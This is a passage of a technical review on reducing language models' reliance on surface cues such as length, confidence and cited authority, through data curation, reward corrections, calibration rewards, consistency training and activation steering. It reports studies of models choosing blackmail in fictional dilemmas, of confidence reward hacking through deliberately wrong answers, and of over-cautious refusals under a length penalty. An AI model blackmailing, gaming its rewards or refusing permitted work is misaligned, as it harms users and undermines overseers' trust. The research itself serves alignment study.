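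| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even on questions that no document was written to match. Tice and colleagues observe that their documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and then rejecting it, whereas the filtered text rarely presents that choice. If surface cues work the same way, deleting padded and overconfident text would help less than adding examples of a reader who notices these flaws and isn't persuaded.

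The effect survived later training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Without that prompt, the rate was 15.2% when the documents were added only in the last 1% of base training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Adding them late takes less compute because it can start from an existing base model, while a full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. The method lowered scores on a set of capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Each version had only one training run, and picking the acceptable action from a list of two is probably easier than noticing that a persuasive text has little substance.

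Such training seems to generalize better when it includes reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

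A set of 3 million tokens did as well as those 85 million, although it looked much less like the test. In this smaller set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

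Training on discussions of the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. In one experiment it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results are evidence against the most obvious way to reduce cue reliance, which is to train on thousands of examples of an assistant keeping its answer when a user cites a professor. A model could learn from these examples to resist citations of professors but still be swayed just as much by textbooks and long arguments. Examples that explain why a particular citation adds nothing, or that advise a user on how much weight to give an expert's letter, are more likely to generalize to other cues. This is a prediction, because Kutasov and colleagues measured harmful actions, not the effect of surface cues.

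Documents used in training can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their developer's specification before fine-tuning them. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could take on different values depending on the documents. An example in which an assistant rejects a padded argument might teach a model to distrust length or to check reasons, and earlier documents could influence which of these it learns.

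### Curating the example responses

If a model's reliance on a cue first appears at SFT, the developer can change the SFT data instead of the pretraining data, which is a much smaller job. In Tice and colleagues' models, SFT used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for base training.

Yang and colleagues recommend curating data from pretraining and SFT onward, because their models were already sycophantic before preference training. They did not retrain a model on curated data, so nobody knows how much this would help. Their activation measure would also make a poor filter by itself, since it seems to pick up more than sycophancy. A developer could instead search the data for responses in which the assistant gives way to an expert without a reason or cites sources that do not exist. The developer could then rewrite those responses, retrain from the same base model, and compare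 the new model with the original.

The search should include midtraining data, since yielding in OLMo-3 7B rose when instruction data was added at that stage. Huang and Cai also found that one post-training route from that model's base raised capitulation and another lowered it, by up to about 15 points, so the choice of later data can matter. But SFT may not be able to undo everything the base model learned, since in Itzhak and colleagues' experiments the base model shaped cognitive biases more than the instruction data did.

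Synthetic SFT examples have been used against sycophancy since at least 2023, when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on responses generated in bulk from templates. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which reused their code, the method drops questions that the model cannot already answer and mixes the rest with ordinary instruction data. Dropping those questions matters because, when the model doesn't know the answer, an example that contradicts the user may teach it only to contradict. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) says the method reduces agreement with users' opinions on language-processing tasks. The later results from Anthropic suggest that the method is probably limited because a template can supply the right answer more easily than a good reason for it.

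### Keeping the cues that work

All of these remedies can go too far. If cited claims are right more often than uncited ones, a model that ignores citations discards useful information. In the invented corpus of 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, someone with no other knowledge who believes only the cited answers will be right 60% of the time, while someone who ignores citations can only guess. A model should rely on a cue only as much as the cue predicts correctness, which here means that a citation should raise the log-odds that an answer is correct by about 0.4.

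Over-reliance causes mistakes when the model has other evidence. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 27%, a log-odds of −1, before a citation is added. The citation justifies a shift of 0.4, to −0.6 or 35%, so the model should still reject the claim. A model that shifts by 2 will accept it, and will be wrong in 65% of such cases. Cutting the shift to 0.4 prevents these mistakes and still lets the model benefit from the citation when it has no better evidence.

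The added documents should therefore not all teach the same lesson. Text in which citations never help would teach a model not to shift its view at all in response to one. Alongside documents about invented authorities like Hollis, the corpus needs others in which the ethicist exists, has studied promises to the dead, and gives the reader good reason to reconsider. The mix should reflect what the assistant will encounter in use. Source labels have an advantage here because they let a model learn that citations are better evidence on some sites than on others.

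Tests also have to measure whether models can tell reliable information from unreliable information. *Beyond Belief* (2026) measured how credible models found genuine items and generated misinformation. Even an unrelated message lowered the credibility that Gemma 2 27B gave to the misinformation by 0.19, which on its own would look like success. But it lowered the credibility of the genuine items by 0.30, so the model became worse at telling them apart. In one task in *The SMeL Test*, two sources of very different quality contradict each other, and the model has to follow the better one. That task would expose this kind of failure, because a model that had learned to ignore sources would have to guess.

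The case for keeping a cue is strongest for facts the model cannot check, and weaker for arguments whose reasons are all on the page. A reader who has judged the reason for giving away the piano learns almost nothing more from the reply's length or certainty. A model that judges reasons well would lose little by ignoring length and tone here, though it could still use a citation to a real study whose findings it did not know.

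## Changing preference data and rewards

If preference training taught a model to rely on a cue, a developer can change the raters' instructions, the pairs of responses they compare, or the reward computed from their choices. All of these cost less than changing the pretraining text. But they can make the model avoid a cue it should sometimes use, or make a different cue more common.

### Raters and the pairs they compare

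The cheapest fix is to change the raters' instructions, for example by telling them to ignore length, open the cited sources, and mark factual errors before giving an overall judgment. Nobody appears to have tested whether such instructions change what a reward model learns. The closest evidence is discouraging, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study misjudged factual accuracy in ways their instructions had told them to avoid. New instructions also cannot help with a cue that raters already ignore or dislike. Before paying to relabel a dataset, a developer can test the new instructions by having raters judge the same controlled pairs under the old and new versions.

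The next option is to change the preference pairs. Removing pairs until long and short responses win equally often worked on one of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, but it discards useful data. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a later test by Bu and colleagues, in which balancing the data lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.2 points. The assistant trained with that reward model wrote 125 tokens per response, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. It lost 45% of comparisons with an assistant trained on the unbalanced data and won 25%.

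Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it. The original chosen response remained the preferred one, so the response with the feature was always the rejected one. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Averaged over five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

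This average combines very different results for individual features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these rises overcorrection, because the reward models had favoured lists no more than people did and had favoured agreement less than people did.

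Adding only pairs in which the feature loses can overcorrect. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 of 100 comparisons, and length is all that the reward model can detect (invented figures). If a developer adds 20 pairs in which the longer answer loses, it wins 60 of 120 and the preference disappears. With 60 such pairs, it wins 60 of 160, and its best-fitting reward is about 0.5 lower than the shorter answer's. To teach that length is irrelevant, a developer could lengthen the chosen response in half of the new pairs and the rejected response in the other half.

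Citations need the same treatment, but none of these experiments tested it. An audit cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that a leading reward model scored answers higher when they contained a fabricated quotation from a named official. Preference pairs in which Margaret Hollis appears only in the worse reply might correct this. As with pretraining documents, the developer should mix these with pairs in which a real and relevant source improves the answer.

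### Correcting the score

A developer who cannot change the data can subtract something from the reward. The simplest correction is a length penalty,

corrected reward = r − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where λ sets its size. This assumes that each extra token earns the same undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steeply with length among short responses, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly. If the undeserved reward rises by 1 over the first 100 tokens and then stops, a penalty of 1 per 100 tokens is right for a 100-token answer but takes 2 points too many from a 300-token one.

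A more flexible correction estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested one such method with five reward models. Across all prompts, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But reward models are used to choose between answers to the same prompt, so the researchers had each model pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt and measured the correlation within each set of 64. They did the same for a method from Fein and colleagues that changes the reward model's internal activations.

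| Average over five reward models | No correction | Average for length subtracted | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of within-prompt correlation, chat | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Size of within-prompt correlation, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the average made the within-prompt correlation slightly stronger. On chat prompts, the correlation also changed sign for three reward models, which now scored shorter answers higher. As with citations and topics, a trend across prompts can differ from the trend within them. The comparison is not fully independent, because three of the researchers had also developed the method that did better.

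That method works as follows:

1. Give the reward model concise and verbose correct answers to the same questions, and record its final layer of activations, h, for each.
2. Subtract the average for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. When scoring a new response, replace h with h − α(p·h)p, where α is usually 1. This removes the part of h that lies along p.

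If the reward is a linear function w·h of these activations, as it is in most reward models, the correction changes it by −α(p·h)(w·p). The sign of w·p shows whether the reward model favours or penalises verbosity, so the same procedure can correct either fault. This is useful because curating data against verbosity had produced reward models that sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Removing the direction narrowed the gap for these models and for the older DeBERTa model, which favoured length. On RewardBench 2, it lowered DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

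Fein and colleagues also removed a direction for hedging. Afterward, every reward model preferred the direct version of an answer when it could identify the correct answer, and the hedged version when it could not. Removing directions for stated confidence was less reliable. They measured the correlation between the confidence label each reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune the correction for each reward model.

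The method could not reduce a reward model's preference for agreeing with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing its preference for agreeing with right ones, or causing other harm. Correcting deference may be harder than correcting length because a model should often accept what an expert or a user tells it.

### Training a reward model to separate the cue from quality

A developer can also train a reward model to separate length from quality, rather than correct a finished one. ODIN, one of the best-known designs, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes the first to correlate with length and the second not to, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, assistants trained with ODIN scored better than others at the same response length, but Bu and colleagues found no advantage when they reimplemented it. Their version adds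 the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt, since some questions need long answers. An assistant trained with it won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected assistant and lost 28%, while giving shorter responses.

Zhao and colleagues handle the curved relation between length and reward by training two models in turn. A small network takes only a response's length as input and learns to predict its reward. The reward model then learns to fit the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The reward model's accuracy fell on pairs where raters had chosen the longer response and rose on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one.

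They argue that the fall in accuracy is a sign of success. Raters chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, and a model could score 100% on that subset by judging length alone. This is a fair point, but some of the longer responses were presumably chosen because they were more complete, and a reward model that had stopped rewarding completeness would show the same fall.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises a reward model when the distribution of its scores varies with the amount of the cue in a text. For example, it groups responses by length and pushes the groups' score distributions closer to each other. One version compares all responses at once. Another compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected ones only with rejected ones, so that better answers can still score higher if they happen to be longer.

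To test the penalty on agreement, they built a dataset in which "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. On 92.7% of test prompts, an assistant trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses. That share fell to 62.6% with the first version of the penalty and 19.8% with the second. The user's suggestion in these prompts was correct, so the experiment shows that the method can reduce a model's use of a stock phrase, but not that it stops the model from agreeing with mistakes. In a separate test on film reviews, the second version reduced bias but lowered accuracy by up to 21 points.

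### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An assistant should sound sure when it is likely to be right, so rewards should ideally take confidence into account but ignore length. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer, then tried two ways to reward confidence selectively.

One retrains the reward model. For a chosen response C and a rejected response R, each with a high or a low confidence score attached, it minimises

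−log σ(r(C, high) − r(C, low)) − log σ(r(R, low) − r(R, high)).

The reward model therefore learns to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. After training with this reward, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics was 6.4 points lower than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

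The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) from a response, scores the rest to get r, and then uses

r + 2(r − average recent r)(s − 0.5).

A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and loses 0.8 if it stated 0.1. The signs reverse for a response that scores 1 below average. Neither method needs an answer key, so a developer could use either on the question about the grandmother's piano. But both treat the preferred response as the correct one. If a reward model overrates padded answers, these methods will train the assistant to state high confidence in them.

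Where an answer key exists, the reward can use correctness itself. *Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, pays

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

for an answer with stated confidence q. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is 0.6, its expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, since it doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

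Some penalties of this kind can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1[correct] plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With p = 0.6, an honest answer would receive −0.07 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets, and derives conditions that rule it out. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

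These methods train a model to give accurate numerical confidence estimates for its answers. They do not directly change its tone or how much it yields to a user who sounds sure.

### A length penalty that damaged accuracy

An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the clearest warning about correcting one cue at a time. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on a public set of prompts. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sampling four responses to each prompt and rewarding each one relative to the others. The reward included the length penalty given above, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models for 600 steps at each setting.

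| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence, trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error, trivia | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

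The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held. But at the highest penalty, the model's trivia accuracy was 15 points lower than without the penalty, while its stated confidence was slightly higher. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. The runs without a penalty showed none of them, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them.

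The paper uses the term *Reward Bias Substitution* for this kind of failure, in which correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto another. The proposed mechanism is that hedges make answers longer. At λ = 8, deleting an eight-token hedge lowers the penalty by 0.64, and the reward model may also give the more direct answer a higher score.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not measure whether the trained model's rewards depended more on confidence. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew by 19 points, but only 4 of those came from higher confidence and the rest from lower accuracy. It is unclear why a length penalty would reduce a model's accuracy on trivia. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. Most of the changes at λ = 4 were too small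 to distinguish from chance. The experiment used one assistant, one reward model and one set of prompts. The rate at which the model gave up correct answers when challenged did not change significantly.

Other side effects are possible. The paper describes a study by Miao and colleagues in which over-cautious refusals appeared late in training under a similar length penalty.

### Why fixed pairs cannot reveal this

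Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. But optimisation changes what the assistant writes, so the reward model then has to score responses that may be rare in that collection. A perfect correction for length can make confident answers far more common, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer, all equally likely at first, and training multiplies each one's probability by exp(r/κ), with κ = 0.5.

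| Kind of answer | Original reward | Share after training | Reward corrected for length | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 2 | 87% | 0 | 11% |
| Short and confident | 1 | 12% | 1 | 79% |
| Short and hedged | 0 | 2% | 0 | 11% |

The correction removes exactly the two points that the reward model had added for length. The corrected model gives the same score to two hedged answers that differ only in length, as it should. It still rewards confidence as much as before, but the share of confident answers rises from 12% to 79% because the long answers that used to outscore them no longer do.

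The outcome also depends on the starting model. If one in a thousand of its answers were short and confident, with the rest split evenly between the other two kinds, the same corrected reward would raise the share of confident answers to just 0.7%. The test on fixed pairs would give the same result in both cases.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. It constructs four starting models that would get identical scores on any test using the fixed data, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. Training against the same corrected reward then succeeds cleanly in the first model, succeeds with a side effect in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. A tester can tell these outcomes apart by measuring what the models write after training, but not by adding more examples or features to the fixed test.

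The researchers then checked 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own retests. Twelve others reported better results after training or selection but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of the assistant's responses. None of the 30 reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without side effects, and none measured confidence in the resulting model's answers.

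This finding shows only that evidence is missing, so many of the methods may work well. The same evidence is missing from the paper by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which is not among the 30. They tested their reward models on fixed pairs and RewardBench but did not train an assistant with them.

### How to validate a repair

A developer can close this gap with the following procedure, which adapts the paper's recommendations to the three cues:

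1. Test the original and corrected reward models on controlled pairs for length, confidence and cited authority, including pairs in which the version with the cue is correct and pairs in which it is wrong. Compare responses within each prompt. This catches obvious failures cheaply.
2. Record how widely each reward model's scores spread. A correction that halves every reward has the same effect as doubling κ, so it could make the assistant look less biased merely by weakening training.
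3. Optimise against both reward models from the same starting assistant. Picking the best of many sampled responses is a cheap first test. A short run of reinforcement learning is a better one, because it can produce responses that the starting model would almost never write. Use several random seeds.
4. Measure all three cues in the new responses. Count tokens, hedges and citations, compare stated confidence with accuracy, and check whether the cited sources exist and support the claims.
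5. Measure accuracy on open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Where a judge has to rate quality, use one that does not share the reward model's criteria.
6. Test deference and capitulation separately, since a repair to the assistant's writing may leave its response to confident users unchanged.
7. Repeat the comparison with a starting assistant from a different model family.

The comparison between the two optimised assistants then has four main outcomes:

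| Accuracy and quality | Other cues unchanged | Other cues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | The repair worked | The repair helped, but with a side effect |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If quality falls, the developer should try applying only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If a smaller amount improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no amount does, the cue probably carried information about quality, and the developer needs a correction that depends on the prompt, or a different method.

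Moral questions make the fifth step harder, because there is no answer key for checking whether a shorter reply about the piano is more accurate. The developer can still check whether the reply includes the original reason for its verdict, whether its wording became more confident without an added reason, and whether the ethicist it cites exists.

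## Correcting a finished model

People who use a finished model usually cannot retrain it from the start or correct the rewards that shaped it. They can change its prompts, fine-tune it briefly or alter its activations while it runs. None of these requires knowing where the model's reliance on a cue came from, but each can make the model ignore good evidence.

A developer can check for this by testing both cues that name the correct answer and cues that name a wrong one. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measures how often a wrong cue flips a correct answer and how often a correct cue repairs a wrong one. The paper calls a remedy selective if it lowers the flip rate by at least 5 percentage points and the repair rate by at most half as much.

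This test is demanding when the cue is a bare suggestion. "I think the answer is B" has the same wording whether B is right or wrong, so a reader who weighed it properly would shift toward B by the same log-odds in both cases. Any remedy that weakens the suggestion's influence will therefore lose some useful corrections, though this matters only if such suggestions were good evidence to begin with. A fairer test would vary something the model can assess, such as the reasons given or the source's reliability.

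### Restating the argument before judging it

The simplest remedy is to remove the surface cues before asking for a judgment:

1. Ask a model to list the text's claims and reasons, each once and in plain words, leaving out expressions of certainty.
2. Have it list any cited sources separately, with what each is supposed to have shown.
3. Compare both lists with the original, because the model may drop a reason or add one.
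4. Start a new conversation, show only the claims and reasons, and ask for a judgment.
5. Look up the sources. If one exists and is relevant, add it with what is known about its reliability, and ask whether the judgment changes.

The two replies about the grandmother's piano would produce the same list of reasons. The last step would remove the reference to Margaret Hollis, though it would keep a reference to a real ethicist who had studied promises to the dead.

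The new conversation matters because a model that can still see the cue may reason well and follow the cue anyway. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) gives an example from a medical exam. Gemma 2 9B correctly worked out a diabetic patient's expected urine values with and without a wrong hint from a physician. With the hint, it then chose the physician's option, which contradicted those values.

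*SWAY* (2026) tests a related prompt that has the model consider both the user's framing and the opposite one before answering. The prompt brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, including some in which a direct instruction had no effect or made sycophancy worse. It also worked on questions about personal conflicts when the examples in the prompt came from a different dataset. But Claude Haiku overcorrected, leaning against the user when the wording expressed medium or high commitment.

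Telling a model to resist its user can also make it resist better sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four commercial and two open models system prompts that warned against sycophancy and mentioned only the user. The suggested answer was correct for half of the test questions. With these prompts, the models followed users less, but they also followed experts, textbooks and tool results less. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models), though not necessarily equal in size.

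Claude Opus 5 deferred less than Claude Sonnet 5 to both users and credible sources. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would score better on a test that measured only deference to users, but the test would not show how rarely it accepted a credible source's correction.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a user's false claim had about the same effect when only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. If models yield mainly because they treat the claim as information rather than to please the user, an instruction against flattery doesn't address the main cause.

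Smaller changes in wording help too. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that changing "I believe" to "They believe" substantially reduces sycophancy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) finds that models defer up to 9.9 points less when an authority's claim comes before the question instead of after it. Neither change depends on whether the claim is true. Wording also affects how models respond to good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the share of mistakes that models corrected was 7 to 15 points lower when the same supporting note began with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note".

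### Training on prompts with and without the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as it would have if the cue were absent. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, use this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question that names an option picked at random.
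3. Fine-tune the model to give its saved response to the version with the cue.
4. Mix in an equal number of ordinary instructions, with the model's own responses, to preserve its other abilities.
5. Test it on new questions and new kinds of cue.

The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a developer could apply it to the piano question by training the model to reach the same verdict whether or not Hollis is mentioned. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) adds that the saved responses must come from the model being trained, not from an older one.

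Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on users' suggestions alone. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when given a cue.

| Cue | Before training | Trained on its own answers, no cues | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (the trained cue) | 23 points | 16 points | 3 points |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 points | 72 points | 59 points |
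| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 points | 38 points | 27 points |

The average includes two tests with slightly different measures, one in which the user asks "Are you sure?" and one that checks whether answer order changes a judge's choice. Training on one wording of the suggestion instead of many reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by only about a fifth. The weak result for arguments matters most here, because a long, confident reply is more like an argument than like a bare suggestion.

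All the test cues named wrong answers, so the study could not show whether the model had also stopped accepting correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues tested this with four versions of consistency training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For questions a model got wrong on its own, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training greatly reduced both rates, and the average reductions differed by at most 7 points.

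This is unsurprising because only 239 of the 1,213 training cues (20%) named the correct answer. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so a model could do well on these data by ignoring the cue.

The researchers also tried training targets that gave the cue some weight, as though it were right 80% of the time. This made the remedy less effective against wrong cues, and it still didn't distinguish them from correct ones. This version had little chance of passing the test, because a fixed reliability gives correct and wrong suggestions the same weight. It could still be the better choice if the cue really is right 80% of the time. Another version that used the answer key to choose the targets also failed.

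The remedy also depended on where the cue appeared. Training put every cue before the question. All four versions removed at least 80% of the flips when the test cue also came before the question, but two of them removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. A developer who wants to reduce capitulation should therefore also train on objections that come after the model's answer. Placing the training cues in several positions helped with cues at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

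After one version of the training, Gemma appeared to resist suggestions of letters other than "D" because it already favored "D", choosing it for 54% of questions without a cue.

Adding examples of good evidence to training can help a model resist unsupported objections while still accepting evidence. Ma and colleagues used DPO to teach models to keep correct answers when a user merely objected. On a fact-checking dataset, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's capitulation rate by 33 points, but the model corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when given supporting evidence. When the training also included pairs in which the model should accept evidence, capitulation still fell by 26 points, and corrections rose by 1 to 10 points. Across four models and four datasets, the combined training improved both behaviours in nine of 16 cases.

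That is the most encouraging result for training, but the test evidence always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every reference note would have got a perfect score for accepting evidence. A better test would include misleading notes. Gupta and colleagues also describe work by Qian Wang and others, who used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Their models still benefited from correct cues. Unlike ordinary consistency training, this method needs an answer key.

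### Removing a direction for authority

A developer with access to a model's activations can try to remove the pattern that a cue produces. Kumar and Chopra built a direction for authority as follows:

1. Ask the same questions with no source, with a source endorsing the correct answer, and with the source endorsing a wrong answer. Record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the average without a source from each of the other two averages. Add the results and scale their sum to length 1, which gives the direction v.
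3. Subtract any part of v that overlaps with a direction for the model's general assistant persona, then rescale it.
4. When the model reads a new prompt, remove the part of its activations that lies along v, as Fein and colleagues did to correct reward models for length.

The behaviour to be reduced was strong in seven of the eight models. A note that began "According to the verified source" flipped 45% to 88% of their correct answers. In the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it flipped 0.6%.

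To compare deference to sources with deference to users, they fitted a separate direction to each, using only endorsements of wrong answers. The table shows how much removing each direction changed agreement with a wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Source direction removed: source / user | User direction removed: source / user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −70 / −17 | −11 / −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −78 / +8 | −9 / −16 |
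| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64 / −37 | 0 / −34 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −66 / −47 | −2 / 0 |

In the first three models, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by about 65 to 80 points and affected agreement with the user much less. The two effects were least distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

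OLMo-2 does not support the separation, because removing its assistant-persona direction reduced agreement with the source by 70 points. Its source direction may therefore not have been specific to sources. In Gemma-4, the other exception, the authority direction showed whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but removing that direction hardly changed whether the model followed the endorsement.

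Removing the general authority direction was less effective as a practical remedy in most models. It reduced wrong answers on trivia questions with a misleading source from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5, but only from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS and from 83% to 64% in OLMo-3.1. Accuracy on exam questions and school mathematics showed no clear change, though the tests were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points.

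### Can one direction represent expertise?

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how 11 models responded to endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. For example, a wrong endorsement lowered DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on medical questions by 2 points when it came from a first-year student and by 36 points when it came from a board-certified physician. The physician's endorsement also made the model more certain of its answers.

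Researchers built a direction for expertise by writing correct answers in the styles of experts and novices, without mentioning experts or novices in the text. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two styles, then subtracted that average from its activations while it answered questions that came with endorsements. When a physician endorsed the wrong answer, the subtraction moved accuracy back toward its level without any endorsement.

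Joswin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, found that an averaged direction had almost no effect. For each question, they measured how a physician's wrong hint changed the activations at a late layer. Adding that change to the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the answer flips. Adding the average change across all questions reproduced at most 7%, about as many as a random direction did. They conclude that this rules out simple directions as a remedy.

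That conclusion goes too far, because they tested whether an average direction could create deference, not whether removing one could reduce it. The change for each question also probably carried the letter of the suggested option, and averaging over different letters would blur it. But this blurring cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Kumar and Chopra also added their averaged direction and flipped 16% to 59% of correct answers in four models. The studies used different models, tasks and layers. Testing both directions in one model, at the same layers and on the same questions, would show which difference matters.

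### What removal does to good evidence

Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources after the authority direction is removed. They built that direction from endorsements of correct answers as well as wrong ones, so there is reason to expect that models would benefit less. Mammen and colleagues likewise show the benefit of their method only for wrong endorsements.

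The paper's figures suggest how much accuracy a model could lose by ignoring physicians' endorsements. The DeepSeek model answered 54% of the medical questions correctly without help, 92% when a physician endorsed the correct answer and 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. If physicians were right 90% of the time (an invented figure) on easy and hard questions alike, the model would score 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 19%, or about 85%, by responding to them as it does now. Ignoring them completely would lower its score by about 31 points.

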